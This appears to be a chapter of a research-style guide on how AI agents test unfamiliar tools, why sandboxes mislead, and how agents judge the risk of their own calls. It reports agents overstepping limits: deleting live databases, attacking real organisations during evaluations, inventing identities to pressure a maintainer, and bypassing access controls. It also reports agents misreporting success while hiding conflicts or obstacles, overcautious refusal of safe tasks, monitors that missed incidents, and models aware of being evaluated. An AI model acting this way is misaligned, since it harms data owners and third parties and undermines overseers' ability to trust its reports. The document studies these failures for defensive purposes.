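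Writing a mock by hand takes a lot of work, so some developers have a language model invent the tool's replies. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that Nubank, a digital bank, uses to test its customer-service agents. The simulator plays both the customer and the tools. When the agent asks to replace a lost card, for example, a model writes a plausible reply in the format that the tool's definition requires, and the request never reaches the bank's systems. The model is supposed to keep its replies consistent, so that a record doesn't change between two lookups unless the agent has changed it.

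The simulation was useful for comparing versions of the agent. Alcobaça and colleagues ran four versions that Nubank had already deployed and scored their failures in simulated and real conversations. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the middle two, with a correlation of 0.74. A simpler simulator had a correlation of −0.09 and ranked the best version last. Four versions are too few for these figures to carry much weight. Simulated customers also wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers.

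Nubank then used the simulator to develop a new agent. In a live trial, the share of conversations that customers finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old agent. The new agent also handled more kinds of requests, so the increase can't be attributed to the simulator alone.

This method tests the agent and takes the tool as given. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test how the bank's systems behave, including delays, lasting changes to data and side effects. They consider other methods better for testing the tools themselves.

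This limitation is decisive for an agent that wants to learn about an unfamiliar tool. A model simulating the tool from only the description "Syncs contacts" might reply "1 contact added" because a typical tool would do that. The agent would then be treating a guess it could have made itself as evidence. Recorded replies from real accounts, like those behind ClawsBench, avoid this problem because they contain information from the tool itself.

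### Sandboxes that were silently wrong

An agent that gets an error from a faulty test environment at least knows that something is wrong. Faults that produce normal-looking replies are worse, and Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, gives an unusually frank account of four of them. The study put an agent to work in a simulated Hong Kong investment firm with 415 invented contacts. The agent had to email quarterly results to eligible clients while a manager pressed it to reach more people. The email tool only wrote to a log, and every address ended in ".invalid", a domain that can't receive mail. (The same ending would be a sensible choice for the invented contact in a test of sync_contacts.)

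During the pilot, the sandbox misled the agent in these ways:

| What went wrong | What the agent saw |
|---|---|
| The search tool didn't understand some queries | An empty list, as if nobody matched |
| The search tool ignored misspelled field names | The whole database, as if the filter had worked |
| Every portfolio lookup returned the same figures | Plausible results, even for a wrong lookup |
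| Broader searches returned only the first fifty records, which were the most clearly eligible | No ineligible people, however widely it searched |

The experiment was meant to measure whether the agent would email people it had no right to contact, but the last fault made those people impossible to reach. No test failed because of it, and Voroshilov found it only by deliberately looking for ways the sandbox might be preventing the agent's mistakes. The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45. Later, with a working sandbox and only a vague description of its job, the agent contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. In one run it emailed 220 people, although only 14 were eligible.

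The same faults could spoil a trial of sync_contacts. If a mock ignored a misspelled setting such as "mod: merge", the agent might conclude that the setting worked. If the mock could return at most fifty entries, the agent might not notice that the other 362 were gone.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a rule that would catch some of these errors. The system labels each piece of evidence an agent needs as a value, an empty match, a failed lookup or out of date. It never turns a failed lookup into "none" or "zero", and the agent has to stop or consult a person if it lacks something it needs. Under this rule, an agent checking a test account for outgoing emails would treat an empty outbox as reassuring only if it knew that test accounts record emails. But the rule depends on accurate labels. Voroshilov's search tool would have labelled its failed queries as empty matches,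 because it didn't detect that they had failed.

Voroshilov fixed this by turning every such failure into an explicit error and running a script with fifteen checks before each experiment. An agent can do a smaller version of this before it trusts a clean result, by asking the test environment for a contact it knows exists and one it knows doesn't, and seeing whether the replies differ.

### How fidelity sets the detection rate

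A trial reveals harm only if the harm occurs in the test environment and the agent notices it. In the terms of the earlier decision model, the detection rate is therefore

*d* = *f* · *s*,

where *f* is the probability that the test environment reproduces the harm of a harmful tool, and *s* is the probability that the agent then spots it. In the earlier example, where the chance of harm was 5%, a free test with no exposure is better than leaving the tool alone only if *d* is above 0.81. An agent that spots 95% of what happens needs an *f* of more than 0.85. If *f* is 0.7, the risk after a clean result is still 1.7%, while calling the tool is worthwhile only below about 1%.

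A test environment can reveal one kind of harm but miss another. Suppose that 60% of harmful tools like sync_contacts delete entries and 40% send unwanted emails. A well-filled test account that sends no emails will reveal only the deletions, so *d* can't exceed 0.6, however closely the account imitates a real one in other ways. More tests in the same account won't help, because they will all miss the emails.

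The result is still useful if the agent knows what the test can't detect. After a clean test, the remaining 2.1% risk comes entirely from emails, so the agent can ask the administrator specifically whether the tool sends any. With the administrator from the earlier example, testing before asking is worth about $6.60, compared with $5 for asking alone.

Developers can also measure the detection rate by planting known harmful tools. If a staging environment and the agent together catch all 15 planted tools, developers can be 95% confident that *d* is above 0.82, which barely meets the threshold in this example. Catching 30 out of 30 would raise that figure to 0.90. Both figures assume that the planted tools do harm in the same ways as the tools agents will encounter. Planting only tools that delete things, for example, would not show how often the environment misses tools that send emails.

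## When a test call is no safer than a real one

A test call can fail to prevent harm in two ways. It can cause the damage the agent hoped to avoid (exposure, *q*, is close to 1 in the earlier model), or it can go well but reveal little about the real call (the detection rate, *d*, is close to 0). The first problem can be fixed by running the test somewhere safer, and the second by making the test more like the real call. On a live system these remedies conflict, because a more realistic test can also do more of the real call's damage.

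### Dummy arguments that match something real

An agent usually picks made-up arguments because it expects them not to match anything real. Suppose the contacts service also has a tool called remove_contact, which takes a number. The agent calls it with 1, hoping for an error message that shows the right format. Many databases number their records from 1, so the call may delete the company's oldest customer record. Passing "test" as a name is no safer if a colleague once gave that name to a list that people now use every day.

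Empty arguments can be worse than wrong ones, because a tool that receives no filter to limit what it acts on may act on everything. In SQL, the standard language for databases, a DELETE command removes the rows that meet its WHERE condition, or every row if it has no condition. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls this "the classic agent-generated data wipe". Madden writes for Prisma, a maker of database software whose latest version can block such commands. Calling a function without arguments, as GPT-5 did in Hallinan and colleagues' benchmark, would be a very dangerous way to explore a deletion tool.

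A record the agent has just created is a better target. If the agent adds an invented contact and the service returns its identifier, the agent can try remove_contact on that identifier. This doesn't help if the tool ignores the identifier, but it rules out an accidental match.

Error messages can also lead an agent from a harmless trial to a harmful one. Some database tools refuse a destructive command unless a person confirms it, then name the option that skips the confirmation in the error text. Madden quotes one such message, which recommends a flag "to ignore the data loss warnings". An agent that has learned to read errors and revise its call may add the flag. The refusal is the most useful thing the trial could reveal, provided the agent takes it as a reason to stop. In one case Madden describes, a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables, because the agent's settings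 file pointed at the live database and the tool did not check.

### Effects that occur whatever the arguments are

Some effects happen whenever a tool is called, whatever data the agent sends. A service may charge for each request, post a notice to a company channel whenever somebody uses a tool, or lock a table so nobody else can write to it until the call ends. If sync_contacts charges $2 per contact, a test with one contact costs $2, while a real call with 40 contacts costs $80. But if it charges $80 per request, the test costs as much as the real call.

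Older versions of Prisma had a much more destructive effect of this kind. To plan a change to a database's structure, they replayed all earlier changes in a second, disposable database, called a shadow database, which they emptied at the start of every run without asking. Prisma usually created the shadow database itself, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so developers using them had to supply an address. If the address belonged to a real database, Prisma erased that database while planning the change. The documentation warned against supplying such an address, but the software did not prevent it.

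This reportedly happened to a live database in July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, which summarises a developer's report, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the structure of a personal project's database. The developer had given it access to the live version. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure, but it entered the live database's address as the address of the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

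Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report based on the developer's post, adds that the site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma began rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of changes, so two tables missing from that set disappeared altogether. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

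The agent was planning a change and does not seem to have been testing anything. Planning is normally safe, as with Terraform's plan command, but the agent was wrong about which database was disposable. A deliberate test with the same wrong address would have done the same damage. Planning a smaller change would not have helped either, because Prisma emptied the shadow database regardless of the change.

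Madden argues that such losses are failures of tools rather than agents, a view that benefits a company offering a safer tool. But the new design does remove this danger, because Prisma 8 compares two written descriptions of the database without connecting to any database, so there is no disposable one to confuse with the real one.

Prisma 8 also keeps a version marker in each database and refuses to run a planned change unless the marker matches the version the change was planned for. Madden lists a wrong connection address among the mistakes this catches. But the marker identifies only the version, so if the staging and live databases are at the same version, as they may well be just before an update, the change will run on either.

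### PocketOS and the deletion that was not confined to staging

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

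To do this, the agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Within nine seconds, the live database was gone, and the backups stored with it seemed to be gone too. The most recent other copy Crane could find was three months old.

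When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, or read Railway's documentation. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of a past action from the record alone. But the explanation fits what the agent did. If it is right, the agent meant to delete a volume and was wrong about what the deletion would affect, rather than making a test call to learn what the command did.

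The same belief would make a deliberate test just as destructive. An agent that wanted to learn how volume deletion worked might sensibly try it in staging first, but at PocketOS that test could have deleted the live data. Staging was not properly separated from the live system, since an agent working on a staging task could read a token that worked on everything.

A few days later, Railway published its own version of events, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms that the token gave access to the entire account. Crane had complained that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Either way, the owner's understanding of the token's purpose was a poor guide to what it could do.

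Railway restored the database from separate offsite backups that it keeps in case of disasters. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane on the Sunday. On the Saturday, customers had arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were, and Crane had spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Restoring the database could not undo that disruption, and for more than a day nobody at PocketOS knew whether the data could be recovered.

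Railway's web dashboard waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, so that a user could change their mind, but the API deleted it immediately. An agent that had learned from the dashboard that deletions were reversible would therefore have been wrong about the API. After the incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

The 48-hour delay makes a mistaken test much less risky, but only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume on Friday afternoon and nobody looks at it until Monday morning, the 48 hours will have passed.

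### Invented names that belonged to real organisations

Security tests of AI agents in the summer of 2026 showed that a fictional name can lead to a real target. Although people ran these tests on agents, rather than agents making test calls, some of the causes were the same. In a typical exercise, an agent has to break into a simulated organisation's network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a firm that builds such exercises for AI companies, invented a company name for one of them.

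As Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains, the firm normally checks that such a name is free, but its check missed a little-known web domain. The instructions also gave the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the agents stayed inside the simulation. But the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and in a handful of runs agents took the real domain for part of the exercise and broke into it.

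Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, and that the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website in the same way. In both cases, the instructions stated that the models had no internet access.

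The clash of names would have done little harm in a sealed environment, and an open connection would have been less dangerous if no real site had shared the target's name. Both problems were hard to see from a few clean runs. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, if runs are independent, a pilot of 1,000 runs would have had less than a 10% chance of showing the problem.

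Irregular now recommends checking invented domain names again before each run, because someone may have registered them since the test was designed. The ".invalid" addresses in Voroshilov's study avoid this problem, since nobody can register a domain ending in ".invalid".

Anthropic's other incidents did not depend on a shared company name. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a real public repository while describing the repository as simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the software before the repository's security systems removed it about an hour later. In another, an internal research model lost contact with its simulated target, searched the internet for it and broke into unrelated organisations' systems.

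The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a different kind of failure on the same day as OpenAI. It had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools and work under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a volunteer-style software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

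The agents in AISI's tests knew which simulated networks they were allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, the instructions also named several systems as off limits. But nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that they were affecting real people, or how far they still believed they were in a fictional scenario.

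Each of these agents already had a connection to the outside world, by mistake or by design, so none had to break out of a sandbox. In the incidents at Irregular, the agents' instructions also gave them a reason to be less careful, because an attack on a simulated company harms nobody. An agent with a test account has a similar reason to be careless with sync_contacts, and it will be just as wrong if the account contains the real address book.

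### An agent that tested whether its surroundings were real

An agent that is unsure whether its environment is live can make trial calls to find out. Anthropic's internal research model did this after its simulated target shut down. It used about 50,000 tokens and found mixed evidence. Some sites had genuine security certificates, but some replies came back implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet, then attacked its neighbours on the network as if they were part of the exercise.

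In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test environments and the models' false beliefs. It revised that account in a longer assessment published in September. It now thinks the models were biased towards believing they were in a simulation, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

To test this, researchers showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to separate copies of each model that had not worked on the task.

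| Model | Evidence it treated as real during the task | Evidence a separate copy judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |

The two rows are not directly comparable, because the internal model's figures cover only the period when it was actively considering the question. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because other models did much of the classifying, but the differences within each row are large. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's investigation, the model again concluded in 75% of cases that the environment was simulated.

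The models often failed to recognise that the environment was real, despite plenty of evidence. An agent that has already worked on a task for hours may not be a good judge of evidence that would require it to stop.

A separate copy of the model with no task to finish could therefore help check whether a test environment is really separate. It should see the evidence, not the first agent's interpretation of it. Anthropic found that some of its monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of danger, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

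The internal model did eventually recognise a real company and stop, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But in replays where the instructions allowed it to end a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An agent testing an unfamiliar tool might also need to know that "not done, because I could not confirm this was a test account" is an acceptable result.

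### When a clean test says little

Even a test that does no harm can mislead if the real call differs from it in a way that matters. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, found this out in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent she had asked to help manage her email.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then set it to work on her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. It began moving hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive without asking. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

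Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost in the process. Compaction shortens an agent's context when it is close to its limit, usually by replacing older text with a summary. This may not be the full explanation, because Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and might have missed one.

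If Yue's explanation is right, the weeks of good results gave her evidence about how the agent handles small inboxes but almost none about large ones. If the agent had handled the test inbox correctly 30 times, she could have been 95% confident that it would fail less than 10% of the time on similar inboxes. But if compaction never occurred in the test, the test could not have revealed this failure, even if she had repeated it 300 times.

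A better test would have added no risk. A dummy inbox with as many messages as the real one would probably have triggered compaction, and the agent could have deleted invented emails without harming anyone. Read-only access to the real inbox would also have prevented the deletions, because a permission stays in force even after an instruction drops out of the agent's context.

An instruction can become less effective even while it remains in the context. In one of Anthropic's replays, researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A short test, in which the user's instruction is always recent, may therefore make an agent look more obedient than it will be in a long task.

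A tool may behave differently in a test than in real use for many reasons, and the size of the input is only one. Even if its designers didn't intend to deceive anyone, a contacts service might send invitations only for lists of more than ten people, or start charging after the first hundred contacts. A test of sync_contacts with one invented contact would reveal neither behavior.

### Tools that behave well until a hidden condition is met

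Someone could also design a tool to deceive agents that test it. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, May 2026) studies malicious tools that return ordinary results while an agent tries them out and do harm only when the real call meets a hidden condition. The paper calls this cognitive poisoning, because the agent's own exploration leads it to trust the tool.

Each condition requires all of one group of settings, at least one of a second group, and none of a third group of safety settings. In one example, a search tool is harmful only if the call exports data with cross-checking turned off, includes either of two ordinary search options, and leaves out the settings that turn on cross-checking or citations. A trial search that exports nothing will look normal no matter how often the agent repeats it.

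The researchers built a benchmark of 1,970 such episodes, which pair malicious calls with similar harmless ones. In each episode, a system makes three trial calls to the tool. It collects an ordinary reply, checks whether identifiers and checksums are consistent, and runs a further consistency test in a sandbox. (A checksum is a short code computed from data, which changes if the data does.) A defender then accepts or rejects the real call based on the trial record and the planned arguments.

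Yan and colleagues chose three trials because the defender was largely unable to distinguish malicious tools from harmless ones after only one or two. Its decisions became informative at three trials, and running more improved the results further but took more effort. An agent might reasonably test sync_contacts just once, but a single clean test would have revealed almost nothing about the tools they tested.

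Even three trials helped a general-purpose model very little. The table compares several defenders. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the chance that a call is harmful after the defender accepts it, assuming a 5% chance beforehand.

| Defender | Harmful calls accepted | Harmless calls rejected | Risk after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple language-model judge | 100% | 0% | 5.0% |
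| GPT-5.4 as judge | 22.2% | 80.4% | 5.6% |
| VISTA-Guard | 4.2% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| VISTA-Guard on unseen kinds of tools | 2.4% | 25.5% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.4 rejected most of the harmful calls, but it rejected an even larger share of the harmless ones. The calls it approved were therefore very slightly more likely to be harmful than the calls overall, so its decisions gave an agent no useful information about which calls were safe.

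VISTA-Guard, the researchers' own method, turns the trials into a list of facts, such as how many warnings appeared and whether an identifier changed. A language model trained on other episodes from the benchmark then estimates the risk from this list and the arguments of the planned call. This training gives it an advantage over GPT-5.4, which had no such training. When the tools came from unfamiliar families, the method still caught nearly all the harmful calls but rejected a quarter of the harmless ones.

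The method needs both the trials and the planned call. One of the models the researchers trained rejected 89.0% of harmless calls when given only the planned call, and accepted 12.8% of harmful calls when given only the trials. Given both, it rejected 18.8% of harmless calls and accepted 4.6% of harmful ones. An agent should therefore not treat a tested tool as safe for every use. A trial's result applies to similar calls, and less to a call that adds an export or turns off a safety setting.

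These results may also be too optimistic about trials. In the case that Yan and colleagues print in full, two of the three trials had already reported mismatched checksums. The successful defender worked by noticing these signs that the malicious tool was not completely dormant. If a tool gave no sign until its condition was met, any number of trials before then would show nothing wrong.

Trying many combinations of arguments is impractical. Suppose a tool has ten on/off settings and does harm under just one of the 1,024 combinations. An agent that picked combinations at random would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of finding the harmful one, and on a live system the trial that found it would do the harm. Such a search is also unnecessary, because the agent only needs to know about the combination it is going to use.

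The most informative test of a local tool is to make the real call, with its exact arguments, in a sandbox that holds back its effects. Even this can mislead if the tool detects the sandbox and behaves differently in it.

### Questions to ask before a test call

These questions help an agent determine whether a planned test has low exposure. The agent should treat "I don't know" as a sign of high exposure until it finds the answer by reading, asking, or making a call that certainly changes nothing.

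- **What could the dummy arguments match?** An identifier might belong to a real record, and an empty field might mean "all".
- **What happens on every call?** Look for charges, notifications, locks and anything that the tool clears before it starts.
- **Where will the call go?** A variable named "test" or "shadow" can contain the address of a live system, so check the address itself and what is stored there.
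- **What else can the credential change?** If it also works on live data, a mistake about the environment can become a real deletion.
- **Could an invented name or address belong to somebody?** Use one that nobody can register, and recheck any other name shortly before the test.
- **If the test did the worst thing the tool might do, who could undo it, and by when?** The answer has to hold for the interface that the agent is using, and somebody has to notice the damage before the time runs out.

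## How well agents judge the risk of their own test calls

Such questions help only if an agent asks them and acts on the answers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents recognise many risks when asked about them, but often take the risky action anyway. The newest models are much more careful, but they still spend money without permission and work around barriers, and either can make a test call harmful.

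### Knowing a risk and acting on it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested the same risks at three levels. They started from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model plays the tools, so no real system is at stake. They ran several agents on these tasks and selected 328 records in which an agent had done something risky. Each record became three tests:

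- **Knowledge.** The model reads a short description of a situation and an action, and answers whether the action is risky. For example, a user wants to free up space on a full disk, and an agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
- **Identification.** The model answers the same question about the full record, including the user's request, the agent's calls and the replies.
- **Execution.** The model takes over as the agent just before the risky action. Another model scores what it does next from 0 to 3 for safety, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

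| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Average of all nine models | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

Part of this drop may come from the tests. The first two contain only risky cases, so a model that called everything risky would score 100%. The third has a strict pass mark and uses only situations in which some agent had already gone wrong, so 13.3% does not measure how often agents complete ordinary tasks safely.

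The proposed remedy provides better evidence that the models had knowledge they were not using. Before each proposed action runs, a second copy of the same model, the verifier, criticises it, and the agent then revises it. An "abstractor" rewrites the record for the verifier in general terms, like those of the knowledge test. In one example, the verifier flagged the date range of some financial data when it worked without the abstractor, but with the abstractor it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

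Across the eight models tested this way, the average execution pass rate was 14% without help, 45% with safety instructions in the prompt, and 69% with the verifier and abstractor. The higher pass rates did not come from agents giving up on their tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's helpfulness score, for example, rose from 0.99 to 1.45 out of 3. A single round of criticism brought most of the benefit.

A verifier might stop a test call to sync_contacts because the tool has almost no documentation and the agent has made no backup. But the verifier, like the agent, would have only a two-word description of the tool to judge by.

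### The same gap in newer agents

The models in that study date from 2023 to early 2025, but a similar gap appears in later work. *ClashBench* (September 2026) put 17 models in situations where another running task already held something the agent needed. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and made the other one fail. Agents did this even after explicitly recognising the conflict, and in 31.9% of the successful cases they reported success without mentioning the conflict or what they had done about it. Telling agents to protect existing tasks reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

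*SEAM* (November 2026) similarly concludes that agents operating a computer through its screen recognize the harm but cause it anyway. Its hazards are everyday ones, such as allergies and medication interactions, and an agent can spot them only by combining two harmless-looking facts. In the earlier tests, an agent could do well by treating everything as dangerous. *SEAM* prevents this by pairing every hazardous task with a matching harmless one. It also determines outcomes from logs, without using a model as a judge.

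Agents may also treat an instruction as sufficient permission. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the request escalated from archiving a limited set of items to deleting everything. The agent did so and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. In another case, Gemini 3 Flash published an internal analysis to a mass audience without asking for confirmation.

Outright destruction seems much rarer when researchers don't build the task around a conflict. *InfraBench* (2026) examined the logs of 515 trials in which agents repaired and maintained servers. A review flagged 27 actions, of which only three were destructive file operations. These included deleting a live copy of a database's contents and wiping a server to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault. The review reported only the problems that survived its screening, so it could have missed others.

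### Pausing for a stated reason

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the term "compliance bias" for an agent's tendency to proceed without the information or permission it needs. The paper's remedy is informed abstention, a pause that blocks the next call, identifies what is missing and leads to a specific next step. It distinguishes three gaps that justify a pause.

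| Gap | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user says "give Sarah a bonus" but gives no amount | Ask for the amount |
| Verification | A form gives no sign of whether it went through | Make one limited check, then continue or hand over to a person |
| Authority | The next call would delete a database, and nobody has approved that deletion | State what the call will change and ask for approval |

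A program between the agent and its tools enforces the pauses with three checkpoints. The first checks that a call includes every required field. The second checks the state of the system, retrying up to five times at half-second intervals. The third uses a separate model to read the conversation and decide whether the user has approved this particular action. The checkpoints run outside the agent, so a misleading message in its context can't switch them off.

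Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models in 144 simulated scenarios from human resources and server administration. The agent should have paused in 120 of them and gone ahead in the other 24, where the user had supplied whatever was missing. Each cell below shows the share of hazardous scenarios in which the system stopped, followed by the share of safe tasks it completed.

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checkpoints |
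|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |

Even without a policy, Claude Opus 4.6 was too cautious in the safe scenarios and too bold in many hazardous ones. When told to be careful, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Each safe task is worth about four percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the large ones still suggest that checkpoints are more reliable than a written policy. Some of the remaining failures in hazardous scenarios may be harmless cases in which the agent refused without calling a tool, so the checkpoints had nothing to block.

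These checkpoints would not automatically catch a bad test of sync_contacts. The call passes the first check because it has its one required field. The other checks depend on a developer's notes on each tool, including whether it needs approval, so unfamiliar tools are a problem for them, as they are for Cordon. Requiring approval for any tool without notes would be a sensible default. The agent could then ask whether sync_contacts removes entries missing from the list. A live test would not qualify as the "limited check" in the table, because that check must not commit further resources.

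An agent that pauses should also look for another way to do the job. *AURA-Eval* (2026) pairs scenarios that have a safe way to fulfil the request with similar ones that have none, and counts refusal as an error when a safe way exists. If a familiar tool can add the forty contacts one at a time, an agent also judges badly when it declines the whole task because sync_contacts looks risky.

### What developers found before release

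AI companies publish system cards, which are safety reports on new models. In mid-2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude Mythos 5 "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions", and rated its behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) gives more detailed figures. OpenAI placed agents in realistic workplace applications, such as email and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. Some agents also received a confirmation policy listing when they had to stop and get the user's approval.

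| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra was much more careful than its predecessor and destroyed nothing in these tests. Its remaining mistakes more often involved spending money or sharing information. These results suggest that an agent trying out sync_contacts should guard against an unexpected subscription or a batch of invitations at least as carefully as against a deleted address book.

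Agents also have to recognise when an error means "stop". In another test, the agent had just hit a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations. When a reviewing model had blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything similar, the rates were 5% for Sol and zero for Astra. The two tests used different tasks, but an explicit refusal is probably harder to mistake for a technical problem than an error code is. A tool's owner could therefore make test calls safer by stating in the error message whether the caller should correct the request or give up.

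OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model supplying the tools' replies. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra in 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged task, a user had asked for fake users in a staging workspace. When the normal route rejected the request, the agent bypassed the access controls without approval, using an administrative connection to write the fake users directly into the database.

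This method is less suited to detecting accidents. The monitor judged whether the agent misbehaved by reading its written reasoning, which may contain no warning if a test call does damage that the agent never considered. The model that simulated the tools could also leave out undocumented side effects.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 models, released in November, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who is told only that the contacts are in the address book may never learn that a test call went wrong.

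### Mistaking a real system for a test

An agent that mistakes a real system for a test can cause real harm, as in the security exercises where models attacked real companies. The reverse mistake is less dangerous, since the agent only loses a little time to unnecessary caution.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These suspicions were correct because the tools were simulated. In the original work, which several different models had done for OpenAI's staff, the rate was 0.76%. That is the closest available figure for how often agents mistake real work for a test, though a remark about being evaluated doesn't prove that the agent believed it or acted on it.

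Good test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. The model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. According to the system card that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Carelessness in a test is ambiguous too. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment.

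The UK's AISI tried to recreate the conditions of the earlier security incidents without a real network. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes noticed flaws in the simulation. AISI does not yet know how much this influenced the model's actions.

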